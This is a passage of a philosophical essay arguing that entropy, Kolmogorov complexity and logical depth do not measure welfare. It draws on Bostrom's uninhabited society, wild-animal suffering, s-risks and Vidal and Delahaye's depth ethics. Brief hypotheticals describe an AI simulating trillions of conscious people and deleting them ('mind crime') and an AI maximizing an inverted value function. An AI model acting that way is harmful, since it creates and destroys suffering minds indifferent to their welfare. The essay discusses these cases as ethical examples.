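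Aaronson and colleagues defend blurring the coffee cup on the grounds that large features are easier to observe than small ones. This is a good reason in physics, but the small features may be the ones that matter in ethics, since a blur coarse enough to hide the atoms could also hide whether a brain is happy or miserable.

Logical depth also raises the question of where an object's history starts. Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, ask whether the computation behind a human being begins at birth, at the birth of the parents, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe. They don't settle it, and the answer could change a person's depth by billions of years.

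### Why none of these numbers measures welfare

Psychologists have applied the entropy formula to feelings. Wright, Jones and Johnson (2026), in *Emodiversity Among U.S. Emerging Adults*, asked 1,411 students how often they had felt nine positive emotions, such as awe and hope, and nine negative ones, such as fear and shame. They calculated the entropy of each set separately. A student who felt all nine emotions in a set equally often would score about 2.2 for that set, whether the emotions were positive or negative. The score would also be the same whether the student felt them all rarely or most of the time, because the formula uses only the proportions.

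To relate variety to wellbeing, Wright and colleagues had to measure wellbeing separately, with questionnaires on things such as depression, loneliness and life satisfaction. Students with more varied positive emotions tended to have better health and wellbeing at the time, but this variety did not predict their later health and wellbeing. Variety in negative emotions did not reliably indicate how students were doing at the time, though it was associated with some later outcomes.

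The other measures don't include welfare either. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a string and a computer, and logical depth also depends on running times and the allowance for extra bits. Vidal and Delahaye base an ethics on logical depth, but they add the moral premise that depth is good to the mathematics.

Putting welfare into the string doesn't help. Suppose one record lists a million people who each have a welfare of +10, and another lists a million people who each have −10. Both records are very easy to compress, and the programs that print them may differ by a single character. In a third record, each person has either +10 or −10, depending on a separate coin toss. That record almost certainly has by far the highest Kolmogorov complexity of the three, even though about half the people in it are miserable.

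## Testing the argument on a complex civilization with nobody in it

A civilization could have arbitrarily high logical depth and contain any number of kinds of things without containing a single moral patient. If complexity is what makes a future good, that civilization should be good. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how ordinary economic competition might produce such a civilization.

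### Why the trend toward complexity may mislead

Bostrom was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, after Dr. Pangloss, the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, the past gives us good reason to expect that evolution, including the evolution of culture and technology, will keep leading somewhere desirable. Life on Earth began with unconscious replicators, which evolved into animals with minds and eventually into animals with language and reason. In the past few hundred years people have come to live longer, produce more and know more. Since life began, complexity, knowledge, consciousness and coordinated organization have all increased.

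The record may be partly luck, however. Suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life emerges, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Any observers would then live on the remaining planets and look back on a long history of success. We should therefore expect to see a history like ours whether life's prospects are generally good or terrible.

Bostrom concentrates on a different objection, that the trend may not last even if it was almost inevitable until now. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which complexity declines. He assumes that evolution keeps producing more complex forms, and asks whether everything we value could disappear anyway. Complexity and consciousness have increased together so far, so we can't tell from history alone which of the two we have reason to be glad about.

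### From uploaded minds to traded modules

The first of Bostrom's two scenarios, the Mindless Outsourcers, begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a model of it on a computer. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, which he calls modules, and connect them to modules from other people's minds.

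Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so there is pressure to standardize. If several standards survive, some modules may specialize in translating between them. An upload can now rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts instead of keeping the skill herself, and hire a language module to put her thoughts into words. Eventually she can hire an executive module that scans her goals and manages her assets, and no longer has to make decisions about her own life.

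Nobody forces an upload to outsource her abilities. Some uploads might prefer to keep most of theirs, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. But they would be less efficient than uploads who outsource and would lose out to them over time.

Modules might work well only when they fit one another closely. The most efficient bundle might then be about the size of a human mind, and recognizable people would survive. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy a skill at will or send large amounts of data directly to another brain. Without those limits, the best design might be a single module, a vast colony of modules, or something as complex as a person but with a very different architecture.

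Bostrom's scenario is incomplete as a forecast, because he identifies no step at which consciousness disappears, and a colony of modules might well be conscious. He acknowledges that the worth of these systems may depend on exactly what they are like. He asks what we should think of them if they are not conscious.

### What people think of complex things that aren't conscious

Bostrom answers with the examples of multinational corporations and nation states, which are highly complex and have human beings as parts. Most people assume that these organizations have no consciousness beyond that of their members and can't feel pleasure or pain. We value them only as far as they serve human needs, and when they do nothing for the welfare of any sentient creature, we "kill" them without remorse. He notes that some extreme nationalists think a state is entitled to human sacrifice even when this serves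 no human need, but most of us reject such views.

When a company with three hundred subsidiaries goes bankrupt, people worry about the staff, the pensioners and the creditors, but hardly anyone mourns the corporate structure, even though it is complex and may have taken decades to develop.

People treat simpler systems much the same way. We don't think it's wrong to delete a program, or to surgically remove a module from a patient's brain, perhaps one that causes epilepsy, so that the rest works better. Bostrom thinks most of us would value alien systems about as complex as a human brain only if we thought they could have conscious experiences.

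Bostrom concludes that we can imagine an advanced society full of complex structures, some of them much smarter and more intricate than anything today, but without any being whose welfare matters. He calls this "an uninhabited society". It might have enormous wealth but nobody to benefit from it. It would be worthless, and a catastrophe, because none of the machines were conscious, not because they had replaced biological humans. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

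Ten years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated this passage almost verbatim and added a comparison to "a Disneyland with no children". People now often use the phrase "Disneyland without children" for any future of this kind. *Superintelligence 18*, a post from an online reading group on the book, places the passage in a chapter about economies in which many artificial minds compete for wages. There, as in the 2004 paper, consciousness disappears if unconscious minds are better at earning a living.

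### A future of work without fun

In All-Work-And-No-Fun, the other scenario from 2004, minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes life good. People enjoy humor, love, games, art, dancing, conversation and friendship for their own sake. Bostrom argues that these tastes were useful to our ancestors but may be useless in an economy of uploads. The fittest workers might do only drab, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

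He explains how this could happen by pointing out that human desires don't fit the modern environment. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men want to. Given enough time, evolution would favor people who did. Uploads could speed this up greatly, because they could copy themselves almost instantly and their population might double in days. Unless society limited copying, average income would fall until nobody could afford to copy themselves often, and uploads who spent time on anything but work would be at a disadvantage.

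Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it. Bostrom has several doubts about this. Much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. They could also have an auditor inspect their minds and certify their abilities, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. Nor is every costly display worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

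This scenario is a less clear-cut test than the uninhabited society, because the workers might be happy. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns readers not to project their own feelings onto an uploaded worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but the worker may feel differently. According to *Superintelligence 18*, employers would probably select for minds that like work, and uploads would be free of some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. If the workers love what they do, a hedonist may have no complaint, while a pluralist can still object that friendship and art are missing. We can't tell which of them is right from the complexity of the economy, which could be extremely intricate even if each worker did the same thing every day.

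The economist Robin Hanson, whom the same post quotes at length, advises people not to disown strange descendants too quickly. Foragers often criticized the way farmers lived, and farmers criticized industrial life. Hanson suggests looking at a new era from the point of view of its typical residents, to see what they enjoy and are proud of, before rejecting it. This is sensible advice about uploaded workers, but it doesn't help with the uninhabited society because there are no residents whose point of view we could consider.

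Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic". He thinks that even if their numbers never fell, it would be a disaster for their share of the world's wealth to keep shrinking, because others would use up resources that could have gone to more meaningful lives. His remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. He argues that only a world order with a single decision-making power at the top could sustain this policy in the long run, since rival powers without it would outgrow those that had it. He proposes no subsidy for complexity, which competition would produce plenty of anyway.

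### Why one possible world is enough

Bostrom uses both scenarios to reduce people's confidence in the Panglossian view. He does not predict either one, but they have to be reasonably plausible to serve that purpose. If somebody proved that conscious minds will always be the most productive, Bostrom would have much less reason to worry about the Mindless Outsourcers.

That proof would not save the claim that complexity is good in itself, because the claim has to hold for every complex world, including those that will never exist. If somebody claims that food is nourishing because it is red, a plate of red-painted plaster is a counterexample, even though no restaurant will ever serve it. G. E. Moore used the same rule in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He admitted that his example against Henry Sidgwick was extremely improbable, perhaps impossible, but held that a single imaginable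 case was enough to refute a principle about what is good in itself.

If a complex society with nobody in it is worthless, then not every sufficiently complex future is good, and the more complex of two futures is not always better. For example, a village of three hundred contented people would be better than a galaxy of elaborate machinery with nobody in it, even though the village is far simpler.

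Someone could accept all this and still believe that complexity always adds a little value. They might prefer the village only because the welfare of three hundred people outweighs the intricacy of the machines. To test this weaker claim, we need to compare two worlds with nobody in either, such as the galaxy of machinery and a galaxy of bare rock. If it makes no difference which of them exists, complexity has no value of its own, although it could still have conditional value. Some people will think it does make a difference, and some ethical theories do value inanimate structure. But people who prefer the machinery may be imagining themselves there as visitors.

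### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

Moore made this kind of comparison, using beauty instead of complexity, in reply to Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick had claimed that nothing outside human beings seems good on reflection unless it is related to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He knew that artists may devote themselves to beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them, and that scholars may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. But he thought that people who saw the alternatives clearly would generally agree that these pursuits are reasonable only as far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human life. Later in the book, he considered the proposal that the ultimate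 good is desirable conscious life, which seemed to him to fit common sense.

Moore answered in *Hedonism* that he did think it rational to produce beauty that nobody would see. He asked readers to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest world they could, "simply one heap of filth" with no redeeming feature. No human being could ever live in or see either world. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. He thought that if we could attain nothing better, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

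If Moore was right, a world can have some value with nobody in it, and perhaps the uninhabited society has some too. But his two worlds differ in beauty, and the beautiful one isn't necessarily more complex. A heap of rotting filth may well take longer to describe than a snow-covered mountain under a clear sky. To argue in the same way that complexity has value, someone would have to compare two equally beautiful unseen worlds, one intricate and one simple, and explain why the intricate one is better.

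It is also hard to judge Moore's two worlds without picturing them. A reader may enjoy picturing the sunsets and feel disgust when picturing the filth, even though Moore excludes every observer from both worlds.

Moore himself soon abandoned most of this position. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he accepted that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his claim about the unseen world was among the most contested in the book, and by 1912 he implicitly denied that beauty on its own has any value. He now held, as Sidgwick had, that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd reads Moore as holding that a mental life has no value of its own without experiences that feel good or bad, but that such experiences aren't enough by themselves to give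 it value.

In 1912 Moore also suggested that every intrinsic good is a complex whole with a considerable variety of parts, and that nothing as simple as pleasure alone could be good. He immediately added that bad and indifferent things can be complex wholes too. On this view, complexity is necessary for intrinsic goodness but not sufficient.

### Agents that feel nothing

The machines in the uninhabited society might have goals, make plans and trade with one another. Some people hold that this would make them moral patients even if they felt nothing. Suppose a woman loses her consciousness when she uploads but keeps her memories, plans and loyalties. If the upload could work out what had happened, it would presumably try to get her consciousness back, and it seems callous to ignore the upload. Another argument starts from our ordinary respect for other people's wishes. Most of us would not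 override a stranger's choices just to make her happier. If her wishes matter apart from how she feels, it is hard to explain why they would stop mattering if she felt nothing.

The upload example may be persuasive only because the upload wants something we also value. We might not feel the same sympathy for a machine that wants only paperclips. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about happiness. If a being is happy whenever it gets what its goals call for, then a machine that has filled the universe with paperclips is extremely happy. For readers who can accept that, the essay describes an electrical switch with one position labeled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Hardly anyone thinks it matters how the switch is set. Someone who thinks unconscious agents matter morally can reply that a switch makes no plans, so the example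 refutes only the crudest version of the view.

The test works whichever side of this dispute is right. In 2004 Bostrom described a society without any being whose welfare matters, but he left open what makes a being matter. If planning machines matter, his economy of outsourcers contains beings that matter, and we need a different example. We could instead use a galaxy where the machines have all broken down and left behind archives of the results of immensely long calculations. The archives would have great logical depth but no desires.

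Even if the machines matter, their complexity doesn't make things go well for them. If what counts is whether they achieve their goals, an economy in which they constantly thwart one another could be more complex than one in which they all succeed, because each machine might need spies, locks, decoys and lawyers to deal with the others.

### Consciousness as a kind of complexity

One could also object that the example is impossible, because anything so complex would be conscious. The best-known theory linking complexity to consciousness is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) reports Tononi's argument that the amount of consciousness in the universe corresponds to the amount of integrated information. Roughly, a system integrates information when the whole carries information that its parts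 don't carry separately. A digital camera's sensor has millions of light detectors and can take in a great deal of information, but it integrates almost none of it because each detector works independently. In a brain, by contrast, what happens in one region depends on what happens in many others.

Integrated information theory links consciousness to one kind of complexity. A civilization could have a vast number of intricate and varied parts that mostly work separately, like the light detectors in a digital camera, and so integrate very little information. Even if the theory is true, then, the uninhabited society remains possible, depending on how its machines are connected.

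Many people also doubt that such theories identify the right thing. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* objects that we can always find systems, such as corporations, that meet a definition like "complexity" or "integration" but don't seem conscious. The paper prefers to define consciousness as similarity to one's own mind, but admits that this has unpleasant results, such as counting people from distant countries as less conscious than one's neighbors. That is a strong reason not to rely on a sense of similarity either.

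Suppose, though, that every sufficiently complex system is conscious. Then nobody could build the uninhabited society, and complexity would be a reliable sign that moral patients exist, but not that their lives were going well. Tegmark thinks that a universe without consciousness has no meaning on most reasonable definitions of the word, but he doubts that we should simply maximize consciousness. He asks whether it is better to have 10 billion people in unbearable suffering than 9 billion happy people. If each person is equally conscious, the suffering population contains about 11 percent more consciousness, and someone who cared only about the amount would have to prefer it.

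## Testing the argument on a complex civilization full of suffering

Tegmark's comparison of 10 billion people in unbearable suffering with 9 billion happy people makes trouble for more than the amount of consciousness. Tegmark was looking for a final goal that would stay well defined however much a superintelligent AI learned. An AI told to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven might begin by encouraging compassion and churchgoing. If it then discovered that there are no souls, its goal would no longer mean anything. Goals stated in terms of matter and energy don't have this problem, so he listed some quantities that physicists could probably define exactly:

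- the share of all matter that is in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- the computing capacity of the universe
- the AI's ability to predict the future
- "causal entropy", a stand-in for how many future opportunities remain open
- the amount of consciousness, if Tononi is right about integrated information

Ordinary entropy is also definable, but without gravity a closed system that maximizes it ends up uniform and unchanging.

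A civilization could score well on any of these measures and still be miserable. It could turn all the matter within reach into human beings and make them all wretched. Its computers would have the same capacity whether they ran pleasant or agonizing simulations, and prisoners may well be easier to predict than free people. Tegmark concluded that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that seems both definable and desirable.

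Suppose we fill the uninhabited society with people who speak thousands of languages and run an extremely intricate economy, but who each suffer far more than they enjoy, from burns, hunger, humiliation, grief or dread. It would be better if this civilization never existed, even though it is complex and has conscious minds in it. Some people who rejected the uninhabited society as a good future may have decided that those two features together are enough to make a future good, and this civilization is a counterexample.

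### Reversing a goal

Kolmogorov complexity can't tell a good goal from its exact opposite. Suppose that a program calculates a value function U, which gives each possible future a score. To calculate −U, we only have to run the same program and change the sign of the result, so

K(−U) ≤ K(U) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. Changing the sign again gives back U, so K(U) ≤ K(−U) + c as well. Together these mean that

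|K(U) − K(−U)| ≤ c

The constant c is tiny, and it stays the same whether U takes a thousand bits or a trillion. If U were a complete and accurate statement of what people value, −U would rank all futures in the opposite order. It would contain every detail about friendship, freedom and knowledge, and an AI that maximized it would use them to work out what to destroy.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies this kind of reversal to the problem of learning what people want by watching them. A person's behavior depends on a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Someone who keeps eating chocolate may like it and be good at getting what they like, or they may hate it and reliably do the opposite of what would satisfy them. The pair (−p, −R) predicts exactly the same behavior as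 (p, R) and is about equally complex, so an observer who prefers the simplest explanation can't tell which is right. The paper also argues that any reward function people would find reasonable is highly complex. If so, a highly complex goal may be what people want or the exact opposite.

On some computers even the small constant disappears. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) studies a measure of intelligence based on how much reward an agent collects on average across many environments, which can punish as well as reward. It shows that on some universal computers, environments that differ only in the sign of their rewards have the same complexity. By this measure, an agent that ignores rewards has zero intelligence, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the reversed one. An agent that reliably collects punishments has negative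 intelligence.

The argument is about goals, so it doesn't imply that the best and worst outcomes are equally complex. The bound on optimized outcomes gives both nearly the same upper limit on complexity, but one may be much simpler than the limit allows. Suppose U gives a score of 1 to one particular record of a million coin tosses, −1 to a million zeros, and 0 to every other string of that length. The best outcome then takes about a million bits to describe, while a short loop can print the worst. Human values may be somewhat like this. If a very good future has to contain many different things, but intense pain is enough to make a future terrible, then the worst future might be dolorium, which is very simple. The miserable civilization would still be terrible, even though it is complex.

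The argument also doesn't show that U and −U are equally likely to guide the future. People usually build machines to get what they want, and hardly anyone wants the reverse of everything people value. But this is a reason for optimism about the builders' intentions, and it would be just as strong if their goals were simple.

### Rich ecosystems and short lives

Nature may already contain systems that are both complex and bad for most of the beings in them. Horta (2010) writes in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* that some environmental philosophers regard ecosystems or biodiversity as valuable in themselves. Many other people value nature partly because they think wild animals live happy lives. Horta calls the belief that happiness prevails in the wild the idyllic view and thinks it is false.

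He builds on Ng's *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), which proposed a new science of how well living things fare. Ng, an economist, defined welfare as enjoyment minus suffering. He argued that without such a science, nobody knows whether the natural equilibrium is desirable, since all species might be suffering enormously in it.

Ng also suggested a possible link between complexity and suffering. In a simple environment, an animal can survive with a few fixed responses. A complex environment presents far too many situations for genes to specify the best response to each, so natural selection favors animals that make their own choices, guided by pleasure and pain. New species then make the environment more complex for the others. If Ng is right, the complexity of ecosystems helps explain why some animals can suffer, but it explains their capacity for pleasure equally well.

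The main argument that suffering prevails is based on how many offspring animals have. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, and an eastern oyster lays at least half a million. In a stable population, only about two of the eggs a female lays in her life survive to replace her and her mate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* notes that in species like these, almost all the young that hatch die within days or weeks. Hunger or predators kill them before they have had much time to enjoy anything. Ng and Horta infer that most of these lives contain more suffering than enjoyment.

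Ng used invented numbers to show how a growing population can have negative total welfare. Suppose each adult has ten offspring. Three survive and have a lifetime welfare of +2 each, and seven die young with −1 each. The total is 6 − 7 = −1, and this net suffering triples every generation along with the population. If each adult had only five offspring and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. That population would grow more slowly, so natural selection may still favor the first.

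Horta roughly estimated how much young Atlantic cod suffer in the Gulf of Maine. He assumed a million adults, 2 million eggs for each, a one in ten chance that an egg becomes a young fish, a one in ten chance that young cod are sentient, and ten seconds of suffering before death. That comes to 200 billion seconds, or more than 6,000 years, of suffering each time the cod reproduce. The calculation treats every adult as an egg-laying female, so half that figure would be closer, but the uncertainty about sentience is much larger than this error. Horta accepts that many small animals may not be sentient and that a very short life can't contain much suffering. He still thinks suffering predominates, because the young that die greatly outnumber the survivors.

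Ng had also offered a more general proof, the "Buddhist Premise", that evolution tends to produce more suffering than enjoyment. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in it. In the corrected model, feelings are costly, and evolution makes the difference between how success and failure feel as large as a limited budget allows. Since failure is common, intense suffering would use up the budget quickly. Each animal that fails therefore suffers less than each successful one enjoys, but there are more failures. If n animals fail for each one that succeeds, the average suffering minus enjoyment per animal in their illustration is

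(1/(n+1)) · ln[ (αM + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ / (2ⁿ⁻¹ nⁿ) ]

where M is the budget per animal and α is how readily that budget turns into feeling. With nine failures for each success, the result is about −0.14 if αM is 1, so enjoyment predominates. If αM is 3 it is about +0.42, and suffering predominates. Groff and Ng suggest that the balance may lean further toward suffering in animals with more intense experiences, which is hardly encouraging for anyone who hopes that richer minds fare better. But these are results from a model, and nobody should mistake them for measurements of animals. The correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates either, as *How much do wild animals suffer?*, a post about the paper, points out.

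Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, think pessimists have replaced an idyllic picture of nature with a hellish one. Predators often kill quickly, because prey that isn't dead might escape, and shock may dull the pain. The explorer Livingstone described being caught by a lion as "dreamy", and rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to pain unless a drug blocks their natural opioids. Even fifteen minutes of agony is short compared with most of the lives people picture when they think of wild animals. Browning and Veit concede that this comparison may apply less to small, short-lived animals, which matter most to Horta's argument. They also complain that other writers list the sources of suffering at length and say little about the pleasures. Their main conclusion is that without better ways of measuring welfare in the wild, both sides are relying on intuition.

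This seems right, though the dispute is far from settled. Evidence about how long animals live, which of them are sentient, and how much dying hurts could resolve it. A full count of the species in a forest would only measure the forest's diversity.

### Large, advanced and miserable futures

Writers on the long-term future use "s-risk" (risk of astronomical suffering) to mean the danger of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Sadism is one possible cause, but they often worry more about indifference. A civilization with advanced technology could pursue its aims on an enormous scale, and if suffering were a by-product, the people or machines in charge might do nothing to prevent it. These writers usually cite factory farming as a precedent. It depends on genetics, veterinary medicine, refrigeration and global trade, and most of its customers bear the animals no ill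 will.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a danger he called mind crime. An AI that wanted to understand human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, expose them to different situations, and delete them once it had learned what it needed. It would presumably vary the people and the situations to learn as much as possible. Such an experiment could involve trillions of minds, no two alike, and many of their lives might be horrible.

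Other scenarios involve settlers who spread wildlife to new planets without considering how the animals would fare, or rival powers that threaten to create suffering as a form of extortion. Nobody knows how likely these scenarios are, and many people who study them think the worst cases are improbable but would be so bad that they are worth preventing. None of the scenarios requires technology to fail, and in most of them better technology makes things worse because it lets somebody create and neglect more minds.

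### Does suffering make minds and societies simpler?

A defender of complexity might reply that the miserable civilization couldn't stay complex. Someone with a severe toothache can't think about much else, and a population in constant agony would probably create little art. On this view, suffering limits what people can think about, so the most complex possible future would contain little suffering.

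Many kinds of suffering depend on a complicated mind, even though severe pain narrows attention. *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, by the philosopher Adams, lists some of the worst things that can happen to a person, including the betrayal of one's deepest loyalties and having to choose which of one's children terrorists will execute. An animal without language, long-term plans or lasting attachments couldn't suffer in most of these ways. A civilization could also be complex even if each mind in it were narrow, since most of its complexity might be in its machines or in the differences between people. And engineers who wanted miserable workers to think clearly might find a way to build them.

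The reply also implies a strange account of why pain is bad. If a toothache is bad because it makes the sufferer's mind less intricate, then a dreamless nap that simplifies the mind just as much should be equally bad.

A similar reply is that complex societies tend to be freer and happier. Dictators often impose uniformity, while people who can choose their own work, friends and beliefs produce great variety. If historians confirmed that this is generally true, they would have shown that complexity is a sign of freedom and happiness, and perhaps that freedom causes complexity, but neither finding would make complexity good in itself. To test whether it is, we would have to compare two equally complex societies, one free and happy and the other enslaved and miserable. If complexity were all that mattered, the two would be equally good.

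The correlation between complexity and happiness isn't perfect even now. The Atlantic slave trade relied on shipbuilding, credit and marine insurance, and a police state may need a vast network of files and informers. The correlation might also weaken. Rulers have usually needed other people to work, fight and pay taxes, which has given them some reason to keep those people healthy and cooperative. Rulers with machines that could replace those people would have less reason to do so. And someone who set out to maximize complexity directly would look for the most efficient way to produce it, whether or not that way had been associated with happiness before.

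### Whether an evil can improve the whole it belongs to

On the most ambitious reply, the suffering is real and bad but may still make the civilization as a whole better. This relies on Moore's principle of organic unities. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives the example of an ugly patch of color that makes a painting more beautiful. Moore's own example was punishment. He thought a crime followed by the criminal's suffering can be less bad than the crime alone, even though the suffering is another evil.

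Roderick Chisholm distinguished defeating an evil from outweighing it. If a toothache is worth −10 and a concert on the same evening is worth +4, the evening is worth −6. The concert makes up for part of the toothache, but the toothache is still just as bad. A whole "defeats" an evil when the relation between them, rather than a separate good, makes the whole better than the evil part. *Chisholm's definition of organic unity* (Lemos 2010) sets out the conditions. The bad part has to be worse than the whole, and any good part that is better than the whole has to belong to the bad part. The evening fails the second condition because the concert is better than the evening and isn't part of the toothache.

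Several virtues may be examples of defeat. Floyd (2019), in *Organic Unities*, argues that courage, mercy, forgiveness and remorse are good wholes with bad parts; forgiveness, for example, requires that someone has done wrong.

Goodness can be defeated too. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman (2015) discusses John, who is pleased that Mary is in pain. If his being pleased is worth +5, his being pleased at her pain is worth −10, and no other part has any value, then the combination must contribute −15. Zimmerman doubts that this describes the case correctly, and some critics of organic unities hold that "being pleased" has no value until we know what the person is pleased about. But anyone who appeals to defeat should accept that it can apply to goods as well as evils. An intricate system of torture, with training manuals and career paths for the torturers,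 seems worse than the pain alone.

Defending this civilization as good requires more than showing that some evils improve some wholes. If the suffering is worth −100 and the complexity is worth nothing by itself, combining them must add more than 100 for the civilization to be good overall. A defender would have to explain why the combination creates so much value.

They would also have to show that the complexity is what defeats the badness of the suffering. Courage can defeat the badness of fear because of what the frightened person does and why, and a brave act may be very simple. In the painting, the ugly patch helps because of where it is. Adding fifty more patches at random would make the picture more complex and almost certainly ruin it. We can also stipulate that the miserable civilization has no courage, mercy or justice in it, only pain that leads to nothing, and it could still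 be as intricate as anyone likes.

The painting also differs from a civilization because patches of color don't feel anything. Adams asked whether a perfectly good God could allow horrendous evils, which she defined as those that give everyone reason to doubt whether the victim's life can be a great good to the victim. Some theologians had suggested that such evils might belong to the best possible world. Adams replied that this would not help a truck driver who accidentally ran over his own child, because the evil might be defeated in the world as a whole while his life remained in ruins. She thought that a God who loved people would have to defeat such evils within each victim's own life, and that closeness to God could do this.

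Someone who believes complexity is valuable may answer that something can be valuable without being good for anybody, so the victims' lives needn't improve. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must accept billions of people living in agony for the sake of a pattern that benefits none of them. Adams suggests imagining that we had to decide whether to enter a world as a human being without knowing who we would be. She thinks it would be rational to refuse if horrors there were never defeated within the sufferer's own life. Learning that the world was extremely complex would hardly change that answer.

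## Theories on which organized complexity is good in itself

A few writers hold that organized complexity is good in itself. Vidal and Delahaye have developed this view in most detail. They base an ethics on logical depth, which is roughly the time a shortest program needs to produce an object. They want principles that any agent could follow, including a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that assign a value to any physical object. They object that an ethics centered on human happiness can't explain why a symphony has value in itself, or whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly discovered planet teeming with life. A hedonist who cares about animals can answer the question about the planet, but the answer depends on whether anything there can feel, whereas Vidal and Delahaye would protect the planet either way.

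### Why they chose logical depth

Vidal and Delahaye reject two ways of basing a universal measure on energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by how much energy flows through a system per unit of mass. No energy flows through a painting, so by this measure it has no complexity, and no value if complexity is our guide to value. Some ecologists instead count the solar energy that went into making a thing. But an aluminum ingot takes a great deal of energy to make and is not especially complex.

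Other writers have based an ethics on reducing entropy. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objects that low entropy doesn't guarantee structure. A civilization that minimized entropy might produce something as trivial as a string of zeros. Using Kolmogorov complexity instead would favor random noise, but logical depth avoids both faults.

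Logical depth also fits the view that things are more valuable the harder they are to rebuild. Bennett proved that deep objects can't arise quickly from shallow ones, so nobody could quickly replace an extinct species or a ruined civilization. This helps explain why people worry more about the last hundred members of a species than about a hundred members of a common one.

Vidal and Delahaye also reply to the objection that people often prefer simple things. Somebody may enjoy an airport novel more than a Nobel Prize winner's, but if they had to destroy the last copy of one, they might still save the prizewinner's. Most people would probably agree, though they may be thinking of the readers who would miss it. To test whether depth matters in itself, we would have to suppose that nobody will ever read either book again.

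### Three imperatives and five ways of adding up

The theory has three imperatives: preserve organized complexity, augment it, and recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. "Recursively" means the help can be indirect. A mathematician who proves a theorem adds complexity, and a book about the theorem makes people less likely to forget it. Somebody may then found a library to hold the book, and a government may collect taxes to pay for libraries. Even a library's alarm system, though fairly simple, is valuable on this view.

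To increase complexity, we also have to know how to add it up. Vidal and Delahaye imagine dividing the universe into parts, such as people, countries or galaxies, and list five quantities that somebody might maximize. Suppose two identical libraries each have a logical depth of 100, and one burns down, leaving ashes with a depth of about 0.

| Rule | Quantity to maximize | Two identical libraries | After the fire |
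|---|---|---|---|
| **Global** | depth of all the parts taken together | about 100 | about 100 |
| **Additive** | sum of the parts' depths | 200 | 100 |
| **Egalitarian** | depth of the shallowest part | 100 | 0 |
| **Elitist** | depth of the deepest part | 100 | 100 |
| **Nashian** | product of the parts' depths | 10,000 | 0 |

On the global rule, the two libraries together score about 100, because a program that has produced one can copy it with hardly any extra work. The fire therefore destroys almost no value. On the additive rule, each library counts in full, so the fire destroys half the value.

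Vidal and Delahaye don't choose among the five rules. They think each has arguments in its favor, and point out that people who want to maximize happiness also have to decide between the total, the average and the happiness of the worst off. The choice is especially awkward for depth, because deep objects are so easy to copy. Under the additive rule, the quickest way to improve the world might be to make more copies of its deepest book. The theory would then have MacAskill's Monoculture Problem, and someone who turned to complexity because they disliked a galaxy of identical blissful brains would have to favor a galaxy of identical copies of some other thing.

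The global rule avoids this result but has trouble with copies of people. If an upload makes an exact copy of herself, deleting one of the two loses almost no depth, even if both beg to live. Vidal and Delahaye accept that destroying a few redundant copies of data may not be so bad, but this is much harder to accept when the copies are minds.

### How the theory handles the test cases

Vidal and Delahaye explicitly conclude that deeply complex inanimate objects have value. On their theory, Bostrom's uninhabited society would be good as long as its machines were deeply complex and kept producing deeply complex things, even if nobody benefited from them.

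Happiness matters in this theory only because of its effects on complexity. Pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive and reproducing. Stress makes animals less able to reproduce, whereas happy people tend to develop their abilities and relationships. On this theory, hurting people is bad because it makes them less effective and damages their "structural richness". These are reasons to expect a miserable civilization to be less complex than a happy one, but they give no reason to prefer the happy one if the miserable one is just as deep. To choose between Tegmark's larger population in agony and smaller happy one, a follower of the theory would first have to find out which had more depth.

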